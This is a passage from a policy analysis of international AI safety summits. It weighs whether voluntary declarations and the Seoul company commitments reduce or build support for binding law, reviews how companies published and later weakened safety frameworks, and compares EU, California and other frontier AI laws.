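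So the frame seems to work best when nobody mentions the trade-off. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an earlier American survey study, reached a related conclusion, that communicating the dangers of an arms race requires explaining the policy trade-offs. A declaration that promises both growth and trust, without hinting that one might limit the other, gives readers no reason to think about the choice. An advocate who endorses it without naming the trade-off leaves readers with the impression that there isn't one.

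### Do weak measures reduce support for strong ones?

Companies in other industries have used voluntary rules to head off regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments to test whether this strategy works on voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

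Two of these findings apply directly to summits. Activists and officials lowered their demands just as voters did, so expertise did not prevent the effect. Broad participation also made a weak measure more reassuring, which is a problem for anyone who sees the 91 signatures on the New Delhi declaration as its main achievement.

Governments can produce the same effect with their own measures. In six experiments on carbon taxes and pensions, researchers studied "nudges", cheap measures that steer people's choices without forcing them, such as enrolling households in a renewable energy plan unless they opt out. In the first experiment, which had 201 participants, 70% supported a carbon tax of $40 a ton when it was the only option. When participants could also choose a renewable energy nudge, 55% supported the tax, alone or together with the nudge.

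The researchers then checked whether people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. They gave some of 802 participants a nudge about retirement savings alongside the carbon tax, and support for the tax stayed at 44%. Support fell from 45% to 26% with the renewable energy nudge. A nudge reduced support for the tax only when both addressed the same problem.

People with policy experience reacted in much the same way. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy, 76% supported the carbon tax if they considered it first, compared with 59% of those who considered the nudge first. A similar drop for pensions, from 64% to 54%, was not statistically significant.

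In the last experiment, considering the nudge first again lowered support for the tax, from 70% to 60%. But when the researchers also told people how little the nudge would do, support for the tax was 72%, and people liked the nudge about as much. If this carries over to AI, a group could welcome a declaration and keep up demand for a law, provided it also says how little the declaration does. However, a host or journalist may quote the welcome and leave out the caveat.

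Results from elsewhere are mixed. Gao (2019) describes a Japanese study by Werfel in which people who had reported their own energy-saving actions became less supportive of a carbon tax, apparently because they thought enough progress had been made. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022), a study of climate policy in agriculture, had a similar result. But Gao's own research found that adopting low-carbon technology improved people's attitudes towards action on climate change. Dana and Nadler (2019) write in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that voluntary corporate reforms, such as cage-free eggs, may either make a law seem unnecessary or increase support for one.

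No published experiment appears to test whether an AI pledge lowers support for binding AI law, so the climate results have to stand in. They may overstate the effect, because a carbon tax raises household bills and part of a nudge's appeal may be that it offers a way to avoid paying. In the last experiment, telling people that the tax revenue could reduce other taxes also removed the drop in support. A law that makes a handful of companies test their frontier models costs most voters nothing they would notice, so they have less reason to favor a pledge instead. The evidence on cost is mixed, though, because describing the carbon tax as more painful in an earlier experiment did not increase the crowding out.

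Americans seem able to tell voluntary AI measures from mandatory ones when they see both. A poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, *The AI Safety Majority*, found that voters preferred required review of AI systems to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The wording of such polls often favours the sponsor's position, but the margin is large. A voluntary pledge is more likely to crowd out support for mandatory rules when people hear about the pledge and nobody presents the alternative.

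### When a pledge raises support for law

A pledge can also help advocates, because people dislike it when their government breaks its word. Tingley and Tomz (2019) tested this in *International commitments and domestic opinion* using the Paris climate agreement, which resembles a summit declaration in that governments choose their own targets and face no legal or economic penalty for missing them.

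In their first experiment, in late 2018, 2,230 American adults read about a future in which the United States had either joined the agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25% or refused to join. They then chose between three policies: cutting emissions by 25%, which would add $32 a month to household energy costs; cutting them by 10%, which would add $10 a month; or doing nothing. Respondents in the pledge group also read whether each policy would honour or violate the pledge.

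The pledge raised support for the 25% cut over doing nothing from 64% to 78% overall, and from 46% to 66% among Republicans. When the alternative was the cheaper 10% cut, the pledge raised support for the 25% cut from 36% to 65%.

A further experiment with 1,248 people changed the size of the pledge. The table combines those results with the first experiment.

| What the government pledged | Prefer a 25% cut to no action | Prefer a 25% cut to a 10% cut | Prefer a 10% cut to no action |
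|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it refused to join | 64% | 36% | 74% |
| A 10% cut | 76% | 28% | 84% |
| A 25% cut | 78% | 65% | 75% |
| A 30% cut | 69% | 57% | 71% |

The 10% pledge is the closest equivalent to a weak declaration. It lowered support for the stronger policy over the weaker one by eight percentage points, because the weaker policy now kept the government's promise, but it raised support for either policy over doing nothing. A modest pledge may therefore help when legislators are choosing between a modest AI law and none. But when they are deciding whether to weaken a strong law, as in the EU's debate about simplifying its AI Act, a modest pledge gives supporters of the weaker version an argument.

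Some of the eight-point difference between a 10% pledge and no pledge could be due to chance, because the two figures come from separate surveys. In addition, the people in the "no pledge" group read that the United States had announced that it would not join and was making no pledge to cut emissions. Some of the apparent benefit of pledging may therefore be the harm done by refusing openly instead of staying silent, which matters to advocates who want governments to walk out of summits.

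A summit declaration may create even less accountability than the 10% pledge. Respondents could see that doing nothing would break a promise to cut emissions by 10%. A government that passes no AI law breaks no promise in the New Delhi declaration, so campaigners cannot accuse it of going back on its word. Voters may still take the signing ceremony as a sign of progress, so the declaration could make them as complacent as a weak pledge would.

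The Seoul ministers' agreement to identify risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit was more useful in this respect, because anyone could check whether they had done it. Governments let it lapse with few political consequences, although outside pressure can work when there is something specific to enforce. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* found that criticism from foreign countries increased Americans' support for complying with the Paris climate agreement. Shaming worked better against governments that had partly complied than against those that had done nothing, but even partial compliers could reduce its effect with a suitable reply.

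Shaming also requires information that lets people compare countries. Under the Paris Agreement, countries report their emissions through a shared system. In a survey of climate-policy insiders described by UC San Diego, 57% expected comparisons based on those reports to substantially affect their own country's performance. AI summits have no equivalent reporting system. An advocacy group that wants public opinion to hold governments to a pledge would do better to ask for one checkable promise with a deadline than for stronger wording.

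### Does access soften the critics?

The classic account of co-optation is *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the sociologist Philip Selznick. The Tennessee Valley Authority was a federal agency that built dams and promoted better farming in a poor region of the American South. To win local support, its managers gave agricultural colleges and farm organisations a part in running its programmes. This protected the agency from its opponents, but it also let those organisations shift farm policy towards better-off farmers and against some of the agency's conservation aims.

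Selznick's study is more encouraging to summit participants than its reputation suggests, because the outsiders changed the agency. But he distinguished between outsiders who gain real power and those who only share public responsibility for decisions that others make. The farm organisations had power because the agency needed them. A think tank on a summit advisory panel usually has much less, and the host can say it consulted the think tank whether or not it took the advice.

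Research on influence over AI policy mostly concerns companies and regulators. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry might capture American regulation. Birhane and colleagues describe how technology companies sponsor academic conferences on the harms of algorithms, partly to look socially responsible and partly to find academics they can use. Neither study followed safety groups before and after a government invited them to participate.

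The Paris summit offers examples both for and against the worry that access makes advocates less critical. Nick Moës praised the energy observatory that his organisation, The Future Society, had recommended, but still asked for more on systemic risks. His praise could be a result of access, or a fair judgement of something his organisation had won. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also attended, and afterwards argued that safety work should move to a different forum.

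Groups that make mild demands at an official event may not have been softened by it, because hosts tend to invite groups that already ask for less. A group can check whether a summit softened its own position by publishing its minimum demands before it meets the host and comparing them with its statement afterward. If it dropped any demands, it should be able to say what it got in return.

### Would the races continue anyway?

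People who doubt that endorsement does any harm argue that money and fear drive the races, and that governments would compete just as hard without further declarations. This is plausible, since the money announced around the Paris and New Delhi summits came to hundreds of billions of dollars. A short, cautious declaration seems unlikely to have much effect on investment of that size, whether or not a think tank endorses it.

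The security motive does not depend on summits either. President Trump has said that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and his predecessor Joe Biden also stressed keeping the technology away from adversaries such as China (Pew Research Center, 2026). The United States refused to sign the Paris text in 2025 and signed the New Delhi text in 2026, with no obvious change in its determination to lead. Companies that oppose regulation also have more direct means of influence than summits. Birhane and colleagues mention a new political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

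The arguments that opponents of regulation make in public support the same conclusion. Birhane and colleagues annotated 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, the methods companies and governments use to weaken oversight. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* explains that the articles date from the EU's negotiations over its AI Act and from the global AI summits, so officials and companies could have cited summit pledges as an excuse. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest forbids it, none of which depends on a summit pledge. This is limited evidence, because the researchers set out to describe tactics, not to measure what causes weak regulation, and news articles would miss most of what officials tell legislators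 in private.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses a laboratory game to show how a race can sustain itself. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and had a higher immediate payoff, but it also raised the player's chance of a costly setback after winning or tying the race. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round.

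Players were not significantly more careful when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The opponent's behavior mattered most. In an analysis of 338 participants, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, although that result was statistically weaker.

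These results come from analyses the researchers added after their planned tests failed, so the findings need to be replicated. The game also omits the risk to bystanders, a central feature of frontier AI, since each player's risk fell only on that player. Still, the pattern fits the view that rivals respond more to each other's moves than to warnings about danger.

If players respond to what a rival does, a credible promise of safe behaviour could calm a race, which is a reason to want better agreements. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han and Lenaerts, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which developers can choose whether to join a safety agreement, and those who join and then break it face sanctions from their peers or an institution. These commitments led to socially beneficial outcomes across the scenarios studied, but summit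 declarations carry no such sanctions.

AI races would probably continue whether or not safety advocates endorsed a weak declaration, but that does not fully answer the worry about endorsement. Most critics worry that a declaration makes safeguards slightly harder to pass during a race, rather than that it starts one, and governments can regulate a race more or less strictly even if money drives it. If declarations are too weak to do harm because nobody changes course on account of them, advocates also need some other reason to spend months improving their wording, such as contact with officials or the chance that a voluntary commitment later becomes law.

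### What would settle the disagreement

The two views lead to different predictions about public opinion, which researchers could test before the Geneva summit in June 2027. They could adapt Tingley and Tomz's design and randomly assign people to four groups. The first group would read nothing about a summit, and the second would read that governments had signed a declaration on AI. The third would also read that a well-known safety group had welcomed the declaration, and the fourth that the safety group had criticised it as too weak. Everyone would then choose between mandatory testing of frontier models, voluntary testing and no new rules.

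If endorsement legitimizes weak policy, support for mandatory testing should be lowest among people who read that the safety group had welcomed the declaration. If the doubters are right, all four groups should give similar answers. A fifth group could read a welcome that also states what the declaration lacks, to test whether the remedy from the carbon tax experiments works for AI. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 530 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point drop like the one in the climate study. This would cost an advocacy group far less than a year of summit work.

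Opinion surveys would miss the effect on officials, who have more say over policy and hear more about summits than the public does. Evidence of that effect would have to come from ministers' answers in parliament, company submissions on draft laws, and the reasons governments give for delaying or withdrawing bills. If officials in signatory countries begin to cite the Geneva text as proof that voluntary measures are enough, the case against endorsing it becomes much stronger. If they keep citing investment and China, as they do now, endorsing it probably changes little.

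## What have the summits produced that constrains AI developers?

The summits' main constraint on AI developers is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that companies made in Seoul in May 2024. Advocates who favour engagement can point out that sixteen companies promised to publish policies for handling severe risks, that most did so, and that by September 2025 both the EU and California had written such policies into their rules. If the summit caused all of this, a few months' work on a summit text could be one of the best investments open to an advocacy group.

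Most of the events in that story happened. It is harder to show that each caused the next, because three leading developers had written their policies before the Seoul summit and the EU had already passed its AI Act. Several companies have also weakened their policies since.

### What companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, lists the first 16 signatories. They include the large American developers, Mistral in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and Zhipu in China. Four more companies joined later. The UK government added their names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris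 summit opened.

Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the Paris summit. In it, the company would explain how it assesses the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, during training. It would also set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds. "In the extreme", the company would not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

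Unlike the New Delhi declaration, this text contains commitments that outsiders can check. It has a deadline, requires publication, and states that people should be able to assess whether a company has crossed its thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. Nobody is responsible for checking compliance, and a company that breaks its commitments faces no penalty.

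### How many companies published a framework

Three companies had detailed frontier AI safety policies before the Seoul summit: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), published that August, started from those three companies' policies. By March 2025, the month after the Paris summit, METR (2025) had nine more to analyse.

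Some companies published a document without fulfilling the whole promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories after the deadline and concluded that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept their promise. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, cites the group's tracker and divides the ten into four companies that had partly complied and six that had fallen short.

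After the deadline, publication stopped. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, still had the same twelve companies in December 2025.

| Position in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Original signatories that published one after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
| Later signatories that published one | Magic, Nvidia |
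| Published a related document that does not cover severe risks in the same way | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Eight of the 20 signatories had therefore not published a framework, the one thing they had all promised to do by a fixed date. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the eight include all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which assessed nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. Two other leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, never signed.

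### What is in the frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared all twelve published frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none, although thresholds are central to the Seoul text. Nine companies described conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Amazon and xAI, both original signatories, were among the four with no conditions for halting development.

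*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies described no process for discovering risks that nobody had yet listed, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have kept their word.

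These scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Nuclear engineers had decades to develop their methods, while the oldest AI framework dates from 2023. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, also scored companies on what they had written rather than what they did. But their comparison between companies does not depend on nuclear standards. A company that adopted the best existing practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could do much better without inventing new practices.

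### Have companies kept their word?

The promise to hold back a dangerous model has weakened most. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic changed its pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026. According to a reviewer for the institute's index, the company replaced its commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

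The Seoul text has no exception for a rival's behaviour. When some companies published their policies in the week of the deadline, the compiler of the Seoul tracker asked in *Two more disclaimers from both policies that worry me* whether he had missed language allowing companies to abandon their promises "if others are doing worse". The companies could answer that the text lets their approaches evolve, and no one has authority to interpret the commitments and settle the disagreement.

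Clauses of this kind allow behaviour like that in the laboratory race game, where players were more likely to choose unsafe development after an opponent had done so. If every developer may relax its safeguards when another does, the least careful one can lower the standard for all.

Companies have also disputed what their reporting promises require. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model, and published a six-page card three weeks later. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was fulfilling the commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

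The Seoul text helped those lawmakers by giving them a specific promise to quote back at the company, but they could do little more with it. Google had already published a longer report in June and faced no penalty for the delay.

Outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies report about themselves. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether developers follow their own frameworks. At that time, only Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on xAI's answer to a survey. In 2026, xAI did not answer the survey, and its status went back to "in progress".

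The institute and the Midas Project both campaign for stricter safeguards, so they have reason to grade severely. However, the institute had seven outside experts do its grading, and the main facts, namely which companies published a document and whether they later removed a pledge from it, are easy to check. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

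### From promise to law

The EU and California have each given frontier safety frameworks some legal force. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to manage that risk. Developers can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and following its safety chapter, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework.

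The table compares the three sets of rules, drawing on the provisions that METR quotes and on Stelling and colleagues.

| | Seoul commitments | EU Code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Companies that choose to sign | Developers of systemic-risk models that choose to sign | All large frontier developers |
| Thresholds | Company sets them; outsiders should be able to assess a breach | Company sets measurable risk tiers, with at least one that the model has not reached | Company describes how it defines and assesses them |
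| Who receives the framework | The public | The EU's AI Office | The public |
| Legal force | None | Voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties under the AI Act | Binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |

The three closely resemble one another. In each, a company writes down which model capabilities would be too dangerous and what it will do about them. The EU Code improves on the Seoul text by requiring measurable tiers. California's main addition is that a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

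SB 53 holds each company to the framework it wrote, so vague or weakened frameworks also weaken the law. It is hard to fine a developer for not pausing if it promised only to "consider" a pause. The 2026 retreat from the Seoul promises therefore matters even where frameworks are now compulsory.

The Seoul commitments may have contributed to these rules, although neither of the threshold provisions in the table mentions them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), written just before the Paris summit, observed that the Seoul text contained the core elements of company safety policies and that governments might write such policies into regulation. Within nine months the EU and California had done so. It is easier for governments to require something that a dozen companies already do, and Seoul helped raise the number of companies with such policies from three to twelve.

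But legislators in the EU and California had started work before the Seoul summit. The EU passed its AI Act, which provided for a code of practice, in March 2024, two months before the summit. When the summit met, California's legislature was already considering SB 1047, a more demanding frontier AI bill, which the governor vetoed that September. The summit may have influenced what the later rules contained and how readily companies accepted them.

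Signing in Seoul did not always lead a company to accept the EU Code. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Z.ai had both signed in Seoul, but Meta declined to sign the Code and Z.ai took no public position.

Britain is the least encouraging example, because it hosted the first summit, co-hosted the second and has had the most opportunity to turn summit promises into law. Labour won the 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. A year later it had not introduced them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The history suggests that ministers feared losing investment, especially from the United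 States. It recommends that Britain build its law on the Seoul commitments, since companies already do much of what such a law would require.

In May 2024, before that election, Computer Weekly asked a British department when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and called the company pledges "a historic first" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). Critics of summits worry about this kind of answer, in which officials respond to a question about binding rules by pointing to voluntary ones. One press reply does not show that the pledges delayed a law, and the Conservative government had already said it would not rush to regulate.

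### Why governments start with soft law

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by the law scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal, gives the standard explanation of why states make weak agreements. They call an agreement hard when it is legally binding, has precise terms, and gives a third party, such as a court, authority to interpret and apply it. It becomes softer as any of these features weakens. A treaty with vague terms and no court is softer than one with exact limits and inspectors, even though both are legally binding.

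In their account, states often have good reasons to prefer soft law. Negotiating a binding text takes longer, since each government examines every word it may later have to obey. Binding rules also limit a state's freedom to act, which governments guard most closely where national security is at stake. If nobody yet understands a problem well, a soft agreement lets states try an approach and change it later. It also lets governments with different priorities agree on something now and leave their disagreements open.

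Hard law becomes attractive when states would gain a lot from cooperating but each would be tempted to cheat, and cheating would hurt the others. A binding commitment is then more believable because a state that breaks it faces worse consequences. According to Abbott and Snidal, soft law is sometimes a step toward something stronger, but states often choose it because it suits them and never go further.

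All the reasons for soft law applied in Seoul. No one knew how to reliably measure dangerous capabilities, the subject touched on national security, and the governments and companies wanted a result within six months of the first summit. On Abbott and Snidal's three features, the company commitments were fairly precise about what a framework should contain, but they were not binding and gave no outside body any authority. Ministers also made a non-binding promise to work out shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but governments dropped it.

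The rules then became binding in the EU and California, where a legislature could act without the consent of a rival power. Between states, they remain voluntary. The Paris Call for AI safety and security, which Macron launched outside the summit series in November 2026, was another voluntary text. This fits the theory, since a government gives up much less sovereignty when it regulates companies in its own market than when it accepts limits that a competitor can enforce.

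Under this theory, demand for a binding international agreement might come from AI companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each endorsement depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. Abbott and Snidal expect hard law to be worthwhile in this situation, because every party would benefit if the others stopped and would lose badly if one of them cheated. But the companies had not defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended, and they cannot bind governments.

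### What would companies have done without Seoul?

The Seoul summit changed little at first for the three leading developers. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, before even the Bletchley Park summit, and OpenAI followed in December. Ritchie and colleagues say the Seoul commitments drew inspiration from the frameworks of these two companies and Google DeepMind. In effect, the governments asked the rest of the industry to copy a practice the leaders had already adopted.

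The earlier summit may have somewhat influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since both published their policies after it. Governments had also asked companies for safety information before Bletchley Park. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists among its sources an overview of safety policies that Meta wrote for that summit. But Anthropic's policy shows that at least one developer was willing to act without a summit.

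The effect of the Seoul summit in May 2024 should be clearest among companies that had no framework at the time. Thirteen of the 16 original signatories had none, and seven of them published one by March 2025, as did Magic and Nvidia, which signed later. The timing suggests that the deadline mattered, because all nine frameworks came out between the summit and March 2025, and none of the signatories still without one had published by December 2025.

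Nine is an upper limit, since some of these companies might have written a policy anyway. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and SB 53 became law a month later. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are large enough that one of these laws would probably have required them to have a framework. The Seoul summit seems to have led them to publish six months to a year earlier. The early frameworks may also have influenced the laws, which would make the summit's contribution larger, but nobody has measured that.

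Without the Seoul summit, G42 and Naver might not have published safety frameworks, because their home governments had no comparable requirement at the time. These frameworks matter less for severe risk, since neither company is a leading developer.

Developers would have made some promises without the summits, because other voluntary schemes existed. Leading American companies had made safety pledges to the White House in 2023, and the G7 countries had agreed on a code of conduct for developers. But the Seoul summit appears to have reached more companies. When the G7 invited developers to publish reports on their safety practices from February 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so, but Meta, xAI and Mistral did not. Meta and xAI both published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

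Seoul may also have had an effect in China. By January 2025, 17 Chinese developers had made separate voluntary commitments at home, which included defining "realistic safety risk baselines" and managing risk throughout development. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* describes this initiative as similar to Seoul's. It is unclear whether the companies were following Seoul or their own government's priorities. If they were following Seoul, the summit achieved something that a campaign for a law in Brussels or Sacramento would have struggled to achieve.

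The Seoul summit therefore probably produced up to nine additional frameworks, four from large developers, somewhat earlier than the law would have. It did not get the leading companies to adopt stricter policies than they already had, and it has not stopped them from loosening those policies.

### The institutes and the safety report

Advocates also credit the summits with new public institutions. The best known is Britain's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Its funding came before the summit, in the spring of 2023, when the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce meant mainly to build the country's own AI capabilities. In June, when Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley Park summit, his government turned the taskforce towards safety and put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge. The taskforce became the institute around the time of the summit.

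The summit probably gave ministers a deadline for having something to announce, but it may not have caused the change, because both decisions followed the same events. In May 2023, the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed existential risk with Sunak and encouraged him to lead an international summit. Britain might well have built a testing body without the summit, though perhaps later and with less attention from companies.

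At Bletchley Park, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. Cooperation improved afterwards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised the speed of the institute's tests, and Google cited the tests in its reply to the lawmakers in 2025. But the institute is not a regulator, so it cannot block a release if it finds a serious problem, and companies can legally refuse it access.

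The international network of institutes is more closely connected to the summits. In Seoul, ten states and the EU agreed to link their safety research (*Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, a newsletter report). The members that Belfield (2024) listed that September in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* are the same governments that signed the leaders' text in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Close allies such as Britain and the United States would probably have worked together anyway, but it is harder to imagine a group of eleven forming within months of the first institutes without a meeting where their leaders could agree to it.

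The network did not include China. American policy soon changed, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". The members, like the British institute, test models and develop methods, but they have no shared power over developers.

The International AI Safety Report is the clearest example of something the summits caused. Governments agreed on it at Bletchley Park, Yoshua Bengio's team released an interim version for the Seoul summit, and states at Seoul resolved to support further editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In 2023, no other body was producing a scientific assessment of advanced AI with the backing of so many governments. The UN's scientific panel on AI could now do some of the same work, but it came later.

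The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places no duty on any company, but it gives officials and campaigners a shared account of the evidence, including evidence about company promises. It cites a SaferAI evaluation of the frameworks and the study of the White House pledges. A legislator who wants to argue that voluntary measures are failing can therefore point to a document that governments commissioned.

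### What advocates asked for and what they got

In 2023 and 2024, advocates asked for much more than the summits delivered. In March 2023, before Sunak announced a summit, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter also called for new AI regulators, strict certification and liability for harm, according to Ritchie and colleagues. After the Seoul summit, Bengio welcomed the company commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them, as quoted by Tech Monitor. Computer Weekly reported a call for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI development.

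Belfield set out the most detailed plan for using the summits. He proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Governments would begin with testing by the national institutes and strengthen the network between those institutes. They would then negotiate safeguards through the summits, monitor whether states complied, and finally pilot inspections of data centres. A country without certified rules for frontier AI would lose the right to import the most advanced chips.

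| What advocates wanted | What the summits delivered | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A six-month pause on training the most powerful models (Future of Life Institute, 2023) | Nothing | Conditional support for a pause from leading developers in 2026 |
| Regulators, certification and liability (same letter) | Institutes that test models but cannot block them | EU and California rules on safety frameworks |
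| International red lines (reported by Computer Weekly, 2024) | A ministers' promise to identify thresholds, which lapsed; thresholds that companies set for themselves | Measurable risk tiers in the EU Code |
| Regulation to back up the Seoul commitments (Bengio, 2024) | Nothing binding | The EU Code and SB 53 |
| An international agency with inspectors (Belfield, 2024) | A network of institutes, which covers the first steps of the plan | Nothing |

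The summits were most successful at producing things that a host could largely deliver alone or with willing partners, such as a report, a testing institute or a list of company signatures. Demands for limits that rival powers would have to accept made no progress after Seoul. Belfield's plan stalled at the step where governments were to negotiate safeguards at the summits, and neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration contains any.

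A group planning for Geneva could use this difference. Switzerland can invite the signatories of the Seoul commitments to report on them without asking Washington or Beijing to approve any declaration text. It could publish a list of which companies have a framework, what each has changed since 2024 and why. The Seoul text already obliges signatories, at least morally, to explain such changes in public. The eight companies that had published no framework by December 2025 would have a new deadline, and the previous deadline seems to have prompted nine others to publish theirs.

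## Would the same effort achieve more in national law?

Unlike a summit declaration, a binding law has a duty, a penalty for breaking it, an official who can enforce it and a start date. The governments that signed the New Delhi declaration, for example, took on no enforceable duty. Illinois adopted a frontier AI law with all four features in July 2026. A developer that has a serious safety incident must tell the state within 72 hours. If it doesn't, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million, or up to $3 million if it has broken the law before.

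An advocacy group that helps pass such a law therefore changes what companies must do, but it faces stronger opposition than it would at a summit. Companies and their political allies spend heavily to stop these laws, and California and New York both ended up with weaker ones than their legislatures first passed.

### Which laws bind frontier developers

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at companies that build the most capable models. The EU's and California's already apply, and the other two take effect in January 2027. The table draws on client guides from two law firms, Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) for the EU's penalties and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) for the three states.

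| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers that offer such models in the EU, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk | Document the model; assess and reduce systemic risk | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
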